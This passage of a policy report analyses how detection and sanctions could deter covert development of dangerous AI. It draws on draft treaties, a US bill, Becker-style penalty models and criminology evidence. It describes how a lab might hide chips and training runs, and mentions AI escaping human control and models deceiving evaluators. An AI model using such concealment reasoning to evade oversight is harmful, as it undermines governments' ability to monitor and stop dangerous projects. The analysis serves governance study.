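# Deterring Covert Development of Dangerous AI through Detection and Sanctions

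## What is covert dangerous AI development, and what would forbid it?

Covert development is AI development that breaks a rule and that the developer hides from whoever enforces the rule. Suppose a treaty caps the computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. A laboratory in a member country reports a thousand of its chips as scrapped, moves them to an undeclared warehouse, and trains a model there with ten times the permitted computation. Its managers must first guess how likely someone is to find the warehouse and what would happen to them if someone did. Deterrence through detection and sanctions tries to convince such managers that detection is likely enough, and the consequences severe enough, that they decide not to break the rule. A sanction is any penalty that others impose on a violator after detection, from a fine or a prison term to trade restrictions or military force.

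As of December 2026, no general ban on developing dangerous AI is in force anywhere. Supporters of a ban fear that AI systems far more capable than humans could escape human control or give one company or government overwhelming power. Without a ban, there are no violations to study, so estimates of how well deterrence would work come from models, expert judgement and similar older problems, such as ordinary crime, chip smuggling and secret weapons programmes.

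Compute is the computing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure the size of a training run by its total arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours an international halt. It caps training runs at 10^24 operations and counts chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, rated at 990 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a warehouse with a thousand H100s would reach the cap in about twelve days and ten times the cap in just under four months. Real training runs may manage only half the rated speed, which would double both times. The paper gives a 2025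 price of roughly $500,000 for sixteen H100s, so a thousand would cost about $31 million.

### What the proposals would forbid

The draft treaty prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations and requires prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It limits further training of existing models to 10^23. These caps are deliberately lower than 2025 practice. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The main American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, sets a higher threshold. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new federal department had staff and rules in place. A secret run of 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore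 violate the treaty but fall outside the bill's pause.

Both proposals use compute as a stand-in for danger, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. But compute becomes a less reliable measure as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run of about 4 × 10^22 operations would produce a model as capable as one that needed 10^24 operations at the start. A fixed cap would then permit models that its drafters meant to stop, so the draft also restricts research into better training methods.

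Both sets of drafters worry about research that automates AI research. If an AI system helps build a better one, which then does the same, progress could become very fast. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. The Sanders–Casar bill lists six "precursor" traits of superintelligence, beginning with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. It would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of these traits, and the ban on deployment covers use inside the developer's own company. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement. He also argues that the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories already run, because its sponsors describe current models as able to automate research.

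Schlangen means this as an argument against the bill, but it is also a problem for deterrence, because a threat of punishment works best when people can tell whether they are breaking the rule. An inspector who finds an AI agent writing training code would need to distinguish forbidden work from ordinary software work, and the word "automate" provides no way to do that. The draft treaty is more specific about large runs. Above 10^22 operations, developers could use only techniques from an approved list. The treaty leaves the wider boundary of forbidden research to later negotiation. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also doesn't address where that boundary should be, and asks only how governments could check compliance once they had drawn it.

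Both texts are meant to stop superintelligence, which is also the hardest thing to police directly. According to Stan, the bill covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader and included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence by its capacity to destroy humanity. Because an inspector cannot wait for proof of that capacity, under their draft any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, enforcement would fall on training runs and research.

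Developing dangerous AI takes chips, electricity, skilled people, algorithms and data. Advanced chips are expensive, and few companies make them. A large cluster of them draws power and gives off heat that outsiders may notice. Skilled people are also scarce. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to the most advanced AI. Algorithms are much harder to detect, since anyone can copy them and a researcher can test many new ideas on a handful of chips. The draft treaty would let clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents go unmonitored. Running at full speed, one cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

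### Who might do it, and who could punish them

A private company would break the rules to win customers, attract investment and get ahead of its competitors. Its offices, bank accounts and employees are within reach of some country's courts, and the penalties can be severe. The Sanders–Casar bill, for example, provides for prison terms of up to 20 years. Scher places OpenAI and DeepSeek among the established organisations that enforcers already know about and that generally obey the law. Enforcers would mostly need to check what such companies are doing at their known premises, though a company could also rent a warehouse that enforcers don't know about.

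A state-backed company is one that a government funds, directs or shields from punishment. It can earn the same commercial rewards as other companies with less risk of punishment at home, because the authority that could prosecute it also benefits. Pressure then has to come from foreign governments, which can refuse to sell it chips, restrict its trade or cut off the computing power it rents abroad. A company can also become state-backed without changing anything it does, if its government comes to regard its models as a national asset.

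No court has authority over a government programme, so only other states could punish one, through diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions, sabotage or force. Scher's example of such a programme is a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with expert security, hidden data centres and perhaps no outsider who knows that it exists. A leader will accept a good deal of punishment if they believe, as President Trump said in September 2026, that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

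The draft treaty names two main threats to the agreement: covert projects inside member countries by state-backed actors (government programmes and state-backed companies), and countries that never join. It also notes that suspicion alone could do damage. A leader who thinks a rival is cheating may weigh the risk of a hidden project against abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence first.

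Scher's list of likely violators also includes rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, some of them ideologically motivated. He expects them to progress slowly if at all, unless they find a new approach to AI that needs far less compute.

### Deterrence and prevention

Deterrence discourages an actor from choosing to violate a rule, while prevention removes the means to violate it. For example, the threat of prison for illegal training is deterrence, and keeping chips from reaching a laboratory is prevention. Some measures do both. Scher and colleagues want AI chips gathered into declared facilities partly because other states could then disable them quickly, and they expect that possibility to discourage attempts. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, meaning that a would-be violator holds back because it expects to fail, whatever the punishment.

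The distinction separates two of the futures that Barnett and Scher (2025) describe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In one, countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI work on demand. In the other, "Threat of Sabotage", countries lack that capacity, and each holds back because its rivals threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher doubt that these threats would stay stable. States must be able to see into one another's projects, so security has to be weak enough for rival governments to get in but strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the models. They think visibility is probably high while advanced training takes many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

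Deterrence and prevention both depend on detection, because nobody can fine, prosecute or sabotage a project they do not know about, or switch off chips they cannot locate. Detection can come later for deterrence than for prevention. A court can convict a company's managers years after the event, and the prospect of conviction may still have restrained them and others like them. Prevention has to begin before the training run ends, and if the finished model is itself dangerous, a later conviction does not remove the danger.

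For this reason, a detection probability, the chance that enforcers find a violation within a stated period, means little without the period. If inspectors have a steady 20% chance of finding a given hidden data centre in any one year, their chance over five years is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Over the four months that the warehouse needs to exceed the cap tenfold, it is about 7%, so the same inspectors would deter a short programme much less than a long one.

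A ban might discourage many people even with modest detection. Scher notes that individuals and companies obey laws for reasons besides the punishment they expect, and that investors would withdraw from illegal research. He informally estimates that total effort on advancing AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. The estimate covers the whole field, and the remaining effort could well be in government programmes, where the state would protect researchers and might order them to do the work.

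### The law in December 2026

The strictest rules now in force govern who may obtain chips. Under American export controls, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, the company's second-tier product, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the US Commerce Department extended the controls to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. These preventive measures target one rival. They do not limit what anyone may train with the chips they hold, so an American laboratory can train as large a model as it can afford without breaching them.

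There are also rules on developers, but they fall well short of a ban. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, and can require a security assessment before launch. But they apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. On that account, they would not cover a model that a company trained and kept for its own use. A separate Chinese framework names recursive self-improvement and models that deceive their evaluators, but it is only guidance. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes this process as voluntary. A company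 that withholds a model from a voluntary process breaks no rule, so its secrecy is not covert development in the sense used here.

The Sanders–Casar bill, introduced on 23 September 2026, would change this for the United States. It has not become law, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, and he thought this bill might attract some Republican support. Roll Call reports that some opponents in the technology industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the government to seek such agreements.

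Talks between the United States and China have moved quickly for a few months but have produced no limit on AI development. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

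After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or when negotiations would start. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This understanding concerns the use of AI in war and does not cover training, and Bessent said the competition for AI supremacy would continue. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had said how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

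## How do the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty combine to deter?

Economists usually start from a model in Gary Becker's 1968 article, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). In this model, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. Becker applies the model to tax evasion and business crime as well as robbery, and he doesn't assume that offenders know everything or calculate perfectly.

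Suppose a company is deciding whether to train a forbidden model in secret. Let G be the amount it would gain, over and above what it could earn lawfully. Let p be the probability, over the whole life of the project, that enforcers catch and punish the company, and let f be what the penalty costs it. If enforcers catch it, the company ends up with G − f. Otherwise it keeps G. Its average result is

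p(G − f) + (1 − p)G = G − pf

On the same scale, the company gets zero if it obeys the rule. A risk-neutral company, which cares only about the average result, therefore complies when the expected penalty, pf, is greater than the gain from breaking the rule, G. If G is $10 billion and p is 20%, the penalty must exceed $50 billion. It must exceed $100 billion if p is 10%, and $1 trillion if p is 1%.

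The penalty includes everything the company loses when enforcers catch it. Confiscated profits count, so if a court took back the $10 billion gain, further fines of just over $40 billion would be enough. Prison also counts, and Becker puts a money value on a sentence by adding prisoners' lost earnings to the value they place on their lost freedom. The probability p covers every step from discovery to punishment. If inspectors would find 40% of such projects and prosecutors would win half of the resulting cases, p is 20%.

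Most of the research after Becker is about how high a penalty should be. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) gives the standard answer, which is the harm divided by the probability of punishment. The expected penalty then equals the harm, so people go ahead only when they gain more than others lose. That makes sense for a factory that pollutes a little while making something useful. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence believe no company's gain could justify the harm, so they would want to deter every attempt. To do that, they would have to base the penalty on what the most tempted violator stands to gain.

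### The case for rare detection and heavy penalties

Raising a fine costs almost nothing compared with hiring inspectors. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, society does best with a very low probability of punishment and a very high penalty. In an example from *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection produces an expected fine of $1,000. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance produces the same expected fine with much less enforcement. The authority could keep raising the fine and cutting inspectors until the fine reached the most that offenders can pay. For AI the saving could be large, since close monitoring of data centres is expensive and may expose commercial or military secrets.

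This argument depends on how offenders feel about risk. A 50% chance of losing $20 billion and a 10% chance of losing $100 billion both cost $10 billion on average. A risk-averse company would fear the second more, so rare and heavy penalties would deter it even better than the simple model predicts. A company that likes risk would prefer the second. Becker shows that people who like risk respond more to a rise in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty. He inferred that offenders on the whole like risk because experienced judges believed that offenders respond in this way, a belief that later researchers have tested. For such people, lowering the probability of punishment towards zero is no longer the best policy.

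Similarly, deterrence may not rise in proportion to the length of a prison term. Polinsky and Shavell think it plausible that the first years in prison hurt most, because much of the stigma comes from having been imprisoned at all and because people give less weight to distant years. For someone who discounts the future by 10% a year, a 20-year sentence weighs about as much as 8.5 undiscounted years, and a five-year sentence about as much as 3.8. For that person, raising the maximum from five years to the 20 in the Sanders–Casar bill would quadruple the sentence but only slightly more than double the deterrent.

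A heavier penalty can also reduce the chance of punishment. Polinsky and Shavell mention research suggesting that when sanctions are severe, juries convict less readily and offenders put more effort into avoiding detection. A company has good reason to spend a few billion dollars on concealment if discovery would cost it $100 billion, but not if discovery would cost it $1 billion.

### When the violator cannot pay

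A $50 billion fine fully deters only those who have $50 billion to lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. He also imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the company can't lose more than it owns.

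An AI start-up with $5 billion in assets and a 20% chance of punishment over the project's life faces an expected fine of at most $1 billion, however large a fine the law allows. If it hopes to gain $10 billion, fines alone would not deter it even if detection were certain, unless enforcers could also take back the gain. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties in AI oversight, cites work that caps the effective penalty at the capital a court can reach, and other work on companies that arrange their finances to shield assets. The owners of a covert project could shield theirs by running it through a thinly funded subsidiary.

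Prison is the traditional remedy for offenders who can't pay, and Polinsky and Shavell think this largely explains why societies use it for serious crimes. It can also help control the employees of a rich company. The company can dismiss an engineer or cut their pay, but if the engineer stands to gain more from breaking the rule than they would lose from those penalties, the threat of prison may be necessary to deter them.

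Compulsory insurance makes companies pay for expected damage in advance, through their premiums. Without compulsion, a company with few assets has little reason to insure itself, because much of the premium would cover losses that it would never have to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this point to frontier AI developers and notes strong evidence from environmental law that companies behave differently when they cannot pay for the damage they might cause. Compulsory insurance could help with accidents at declared projects, but it would do little about covert ones, since a company can't insure a project that it is hiding.

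A more useful remedy for covert development is to punish the dangerous act without waiting for harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of rupturing, which would do $10 million of damage. If enforcers always catch the firm, a $1 million fine for using the tank gives the same incentive as a $10 million fine after a rupture, and more firms can pay it. A training cap follows this approach because developers break it by starting a run above the cap, whether or not the model later hurts anyone.

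For the worst outcomes, the penalty may have to fall on the developer beforehand. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that no legal system would survive an existential catastrophe to collect damages, beyond any collateral the developer had already posted. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, argues that punishing unsuccessful attempts increases deterrence because offenders then face a sanction in more of the possible outcomes. If successful AI projects would escape punishment, authorities could punish only the unsuccessful ones.

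### Keeping a reason not to do worse

If every violation carries the maximum penalty, someone who has already broken the rule has nothing more to lose. Stigler (1974) argues in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. He uses the term "marginal deterrence" for the effect of the extra penalty for a worse offence. He objects to Becker's policy of high penalties for everything because the penalty for a small offence must be low enough that a worse offence can be punished more severely.

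A laboratory might exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations by using 2 × 10^24. If its managers already face the maximum sentence for that, the law gives them no reason to stop there instead of continuing to 10^26. They would have one if the penalty rose with the size of the run, or if enforcers searched harder for the largest runs. Polinsky and Shavell note that, to leave room for harsher penalties for larger violations, legislators may have to set the penalty for small ones so low that more people commit them.

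The same reasoning favours a discount for confession. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, an offender faces a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection, so the expected fine is $100. If the fine for those who report themselves is $99, a risk-neutral offender will confess, and deterrence is almost as strong as before. Early reports also let the authorities limit the damage. A laboratory that discovers an unauthorised run on its own cluster could then gain by reporting it, whereas a uniform maximum penalty would encourage it to hide the evidence.

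### Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence

Enforcers weaken deterrence when they clear guilty companies, because violators then face a lower expected penalty. Punishing innocent companies also weakens it. Stigler observed that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces the benefit of obeying the law.

Polinsky and Shavell put this into Becker's condition. Suppose enforcers investigate a company with probability p. They wrongly clear a guilty company with probability a, and wrongly convict an innocent one with probability c. A violator then expects G − p(1 − a)f, and a company that complies expects −pcf. The company complies when

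(1 − a − c)pf > G

To deter a company, the penalty multiplied by the difference between its chance of punishment when guilty and its chance when innocent must exceed its gain from breaking the rules. If enforcers investigate 40% of companies over the life of a project and never make mistakes, the penalty for a $10 billion gain must exceed $25 billion. If they clear 20% of the guilty companies they investigate and convict 10% of the innocent ones, the difference falls to 28 percentage points and the penalty must exceed about $36 billion. If they instead convict half of the innocent ones, the difference is only 12 points and the penalty must exceed about $83 billion.

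Deterrence depends on how much violating raises the chance of sanctions, which affects how sensitive a detection system should be. A hypothetical method that looks for unexplained heat from large buildings might, at its most sensitive setting, lead to sanctions each year against 60% of violators and 50% of those who comply. At a stricter setting, it might lead to sanctions against 30% and 2%. The stricter setting catches half as many violators but deters almost three times as well, because violating raises the chance of sanctions by 28 percentage points instead of 10. A false alarm, which is a finding of violation against a party that complied, therefore weakens deterrence even when the innocent party can bear the penalty.

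The risk of punishing the innocent is another reason to avoid enormous penalties. Block and Sidak argue in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence* that exorbitant penalties with a tiny chance of enforcement are a poor use of resources, because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake ordinary competition for collusion. Polinsky and Shavell add that people often take excessive care when they fear being wrongly found liable. AI companies might similarly stay well below a training cap and give up lawful research. Supporters of a ban might welcome the extra caution, but governments would also weigh the risk of false accusation when deciding whether to join a treaty.

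### When success puts the violator beyond punishment

Becker's model assumes that enforcers can punish an offence whenever they discover it, but they might be unable to punish an offender that has a sufficiently powerful AI system. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a decisive strategic advantage, which would let a country get its way in every field of power indefinitely, and describes the technical possibility of one as deeply uncertain. Even without such an advantage, a company could escape punishment if its government decided that the finished model was too valuable to give up. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two countries in which a breakout, meaning a secret advance that gains a decisive lead before others respond, ends the game and leaves nobody able to punish the winner.

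Becker's condition needs only a small change to cover this case. What follows is an original calculation and not a published result. Let V be the value of success to the violator, and let P be the probability that enforcers find the project and stop it before it succeeds. If they do, the violator gets nothing from the project and also suffers a sanction worth F. If they don't, the violator keeps V and pays nothing, ever. The expected result of trying is

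(1 − P)V − PF

The violator holds back when this is below zero, so deterrence needs

P > V/(V + F)

If F equals V, enforcers need a better than 50% chance of stopping the project in time. If F is only a tenth of V, they need 91%. In the earlier example, with V of $10 billion and F of $40 billion, the threshold is still 20%, because the total loss on discovery is V + F, as it was when a court confiscated the gain. But detection now counts only if it comes before the project succeeds, so a 20% chance of conviction within ten years after success adds nothing to P.

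Heavier penalties are also less likely to help. V could be very large if the prize is control of an industry or a lasting military lead, while F can't exceed what the violator has to lose. Suppose enforcers could seize all of a company's $20 billion in assets, and the company believes success would be worth $200 billion. The threshold is then 91%, and a trillion-dollar fine wouldn't lower it because the company has only $20 billion to lose.

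The formula assumes that detection stops the project. If enforcers only fined the company and let it carry on, it would still collect V, and deterrence would require PF to be greater than V. When F is smaller than V, no probability is high enough, because even a certain fine would be less than the gain. The power to stop a project therefore matters more than the fine in these cases. But stopping projects is not quite enough by itself, because if F were zero and trying cost nothing, a violator would be no worse off for failing and would go ahead at any P below 100%.

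A violator must also spend money on chips, electricity and secrecy, whether or not it is caught. If this costs K, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls to (V − K)/(V + F). With V and F both at $100 billion and K at $10 billion, it falls from 50% to 45%. V should also account for the chance that the project fails for technical reasons. A $200 billion prize with a 10% chance of technical success is worth $20 billion to a risk-neutral violator, who is then much easier to deter.

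A rival's threat of sabotage, which Barnett and Scher discuss, also works by stopping the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects major powers to carry out such threats and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threat raises P in the condition above, provided the rival finds the project early enough and can disable it. Research on verification often covers only detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, acknowledges that it stops at detection and doesn't specify what response would deter violations. Would-be violators need to know the likely response, as well as the chance of detection, to judge what they risk.

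### Why fast projects are harder to deter

P depends on how long the project has to stay hidden. Stigler gives a formula for repeated offences: if each carries a probability p of detection, the chance of at least one detection in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Hiding a data centre is like committing a new offence every day. If one makes the intervals very short and assumes that enforcers are equally likely to find the project at any moment, the formula becomes

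P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

Gan uses the same expression for the chance that one country discovers another's secret advance in time. A rate differs slightly from a yearly probability. A 20% chance of detection in one year corresponds to a rate of 0.223 a year, because 1 − exp(−0.223) is 0.20. The two are close at low values, and over short periods P is roughly the rate multiplied by the time.

Combined with the threshold, this means that the detection rate multiplied by the project's duration must exceed ln(1 + V/F), where ln is the natural logarithm. That logarithm is 0.69 when F equals V and 2.40 when F is a tenth of V. If the project takes half as long, enforcers need twice the detection rate. The table converts the required rates back into yearly detection probabilities.

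| Time until the project succeeds | Yearly detection probability needed when F = V | Yearly detection probability needed when F = V/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 38% |
| 2 years | 29% | 70% |
| 1 year | 50% | 91% |
| 6 months | 75% | 99.2% |
| 4 months | 87.5% | 99.9% |

If the penalty F equals the value V of completing the project, a regime that finds half of all hidden projects each year would deter a two-year project but not a six-month one. If F is a tenth of V, deterring a four-month project would require an average time to discovery of about seven weeks.

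Enforcers also need time to act. The response window is the time between the start of a secret advance and the last point at which a response can begin in time. If a project needs four months to succeed, and other governments need one month to agree on a response and shut it down, the response window is three months. If the chance of detection is a steady 20% a year, the chance of detecting the project in time is about 5%, compared with 7% over the full four months.

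Using more chips doesn't always lower a violator's chance of being caught. Doubling the number of chips halves the length of a training run, but the larger site draws more power and needs more equipment and staff. If the detection rate also doubles, the chance of being caught during the run stays the same. Better algorithms, however, shorten the run without making the site more visible. Under the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a run that takes four months today would take about 40 days on the same chips next year. If the chance of detection stayed at 20% a year, the chance of finding the run before it finished would fall from 7% to 2.4%.

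Assuming a steady rate probably makes long searches look better than they are, because some sites will be much better hidden than others. Suppose enforcers have a 40% yearly chance of finding half of all covert sites and no chance of finding the rest. In the first year they find 20% of all sites, as in the steady case. After five years they have found 46%, compared with 67% in the steady case, and they can never exceed 50% with the same methods. But a project may be easiest to find while it is buying chips and connecting power, so the rate could be higher at the start, when a discovery is most useful.

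### Do violators reason like this?

People respond to the odds they believe they face. Polinsky and Shavell note that most offenders have only a rough idea of the probability and size of sanctions. Authorities often keep the details of enforcement secret, and people are generally poor at judging probabilities. A change in enforcement may also take time to have an effect. If a government hires more inspectors to raise the yearly detection probability from 10% to 15%, and potential violators take a year or more to notice, it will pay the new inspectors for at least that long before it gets much extra deterrence.

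Enforcers need a larger penalty to deter managers who are overconfident about secrecy. In the earlier example of a $10 billion gain, a manager who thinks the chance of punishment is 5% when it is really 20% will not be deterred by a penalty below $200 billion, though $50 billion would deter someone with accurate beliefs. Managers who overestimate the project's chance of success are also harder to deter. Suppose the true chance of technical success is 10% and F equals the true value of V. Enforcers then need P above 50% to deter the project. If the manager believes the chance of success is 50%, V looks five times as large to them, and the threshold rises to 83%.

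Even if most managers judge the chance of being caught accurately, the few who underestimate it may break the rules. Ten laboratories that all face a true P of 60%, with F equal to V, would all comply if they estimated P correctly. But if their estimates range from 40% to 80%, those that put P below 50% will go ahead. A policy has to deter the most optimistic potential violator, and a survey of average opinion in the industry would be a poor guide to what that person believes. Governments can try to correct underestimates by publicising the cases they detect, though this may also reveal their detection methods.

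Discounting weakens penalties that arrive late. Suppose a company gains $10 billion now and faces a 20% chance of a $50 billion fine after five years of litigation. If it discounts the future by 10% a year, the fine is worth about $31 billion today and the expected penalty about $6 billion, so the company goes ahead. The fine would have to exceed $80 billion to deter it. Seizing the chips on the day of discovery avoids this delay. If a project benefits the violator only at the end, early seizure comes before the benefit, so an impatient violator gives the loss more weight relative to the gain.

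The danger of the technology gives people a reason to hold back even without a law, but only if they believe in it, and some potential violators will sincerely believe that their own project is safe. In Gan's illustrative figures, a country that gains sole control of advanced AI and survives receives 5 units, and a secret advance carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that destroys all of that value. The expected value is therefore 4 units, before the costs of development. Leaders who put the risk at 2% would expect 4.9 units. If the penalty F is 4 units, the chance of early detection needed to deter them rises from 50% to 55%. A leader who puts the risk at 80% expects only 1 unit, and a 20% chance of early detection would be enough to deter them.

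Confidence in safety may also affect researchers' willingness to break the rule. Becker treats willingness to break the law as a separate influence on behavior, and notes that teaching people to be law-abiding could reduce crime at any given penalty. Researchers who think a ban protects the public from a real danger may obey it even where the expected penalty is low. Those who think their own methods are safe, and that a careless rival will build the system if they don't, could see secrecy as the responsible choice. They expect to lose something by holding back, so their payoff from obeying is below zero, and deterring them takes correspondingly stronger detection and sanctions.

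## Does a higher chance of being caught deter more than a harsher penalty?

For ordinary crime, a higher chance of being caught usually deters more than a harsher penalty. Becker relied on the opinion of judges for this claim, and later research mostly supports it. But most of that research is about theft, violence and drug use by individuals. A company that plans a secret AI project for months, with lawyers and a budget, might weigh the risks differently.

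Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed economic research on crime, mainly from the previous twenty years. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less that it responds to the severity of sentences. In *Deterrence*, a chapter that draws on his own 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reaches a similar but narrower conclusion. Almost all the evidence concerns the first step toward punishment, when police catch the offender. Nagin therefore concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime, but that this research can't show whether laws that make prison more certain after an arrest also deter it.

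### Longer sentences

In one of five imprisonment studies that Nagin finds convincing, Helland and Tabarrok examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious felony can bring 25 years or more in prison. They compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were otherwise similar, and arrest rates were about 20% lower among those with two strikes. That is a modest effect for such a large threat, and the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

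Other researchers found that harsher penalties had little or no effect. In Richmond, Virginia, a programme called Project Exile moved gun crimes by people with felony records to the federal courts, where sentences were much longer. Raphael and Ludwig compared Richmond's gun homicides with those of cities on similar trends and found no sign of deterrence. In Florida, Lee and McCrary followed individual criminal records past the age of 18, when offenders move to the adult courts and face much heavier punishment. Offending hardly changed at 18.

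In an experiment on unpaid fines, by contrast, Weisburd and colleagues found that the threat of jail gave people a powerful incentive to pay, even when the term was short, because jail was imminent and very likely.

Nagin infers that short prison terms deter, but that lengthening an already long sentence adds little or no deterrence. This fits Polinsky and Shavell's suggestion that the first years hurt most. Introducing a serious penalty for illegal training would therefore probably deter more engineers than any later increase.

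Extreme penalties don't seem to make up for weak detection. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of Nagin's 2013 review, concludes that even draconian punishment is ineffective when criminals think there is only a slim chance that the police will catch them. It also quotes the National Academy of Sciences' judgment that existing research can't show whether capital punishment raises, lowers or has no effect on the homicide rate.

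### More police and better detection

Chalfin and McCrary (2013), in *The Effect of Police on Crime*, used data on medium and large American cities from 1960 to 2010. After correcting for errors in police counts, they estimated that 10% more police reduces crime, weighted by its cost to society, by about 5%. Where police patrol also matters. In a randomised experiment that Nagin describes, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some crime hot spots, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

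Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", meaning that an offender sees an officer and doesn't attempt the crime. Faster responses to emergency calls seem to deter little, perhaps because the offender has usually left before anyone calls. An inspector stationed in a declared data centre would also be a sentinel, but a covert project would go where there are no inspectors. The hot-spot studies found no material shift of crime to neighbouring streets, but a company choosing a site for a secret data centre would have more reason than a street robber to look for an unwatched place, and much more time to find one.

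Nagin also describes a case suggesting that patrols deter some crimes less than others. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but the effect on crimes like fraud was smaller. This is a single case from an older account, but fraud resembles covert AI development more closely than robbery does. People plan both in advance and carry them out indoors, where no patrol would see them.

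Evidence from DNA databases is more useful here, because a database helps the police identify offenders after a crime. *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø) studies a large expansion of Denmark's database. Registration reduced reoffending over the following year by up to 42%, and it made the police more likely to identify those who did reoffend. The researchers calculated from these two effects that a 1% higher detection probability, such as a rise from 20% to 20.2%, reduces crime by more than 2%.

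None of the sentencing studies found that harsher penalties had an effect that large. The DNA result also qualifies Nagin's view that there is limited evidence that catching offenders deters crime. People who have given a DNA sample know that their own risk of being caught has gone up, whereas few would notice that a city had hired more detectives. A register that linked every AI chip to a named owner might have a similar effect, because owners would know that inspectors could trace a missing chip to them.

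### Speed and the HOPE trials

Reviewers are less sure about the speed of punishment. NSI (2024), a research company, ranks speed behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin notes that researchers have studied speed far less, partly because it is hard to measure. Its effect is unclear even in theory, since someone who owes a fine gains by paying later, but someone who faces jail may prefer to serve the sentence sooner.

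The best-known test of swift and certain punishment began in Honolulu in 2004. Judge Steven Alm thought ordinary probation let people break the rules many times before a court sent them to prison for a long term. In his programme, Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), a judge first gave probationers a clear warning, and officers then tested them for drugs at random. Every failed test or missed appointment led to a quick arrest and usually a few days in jail.

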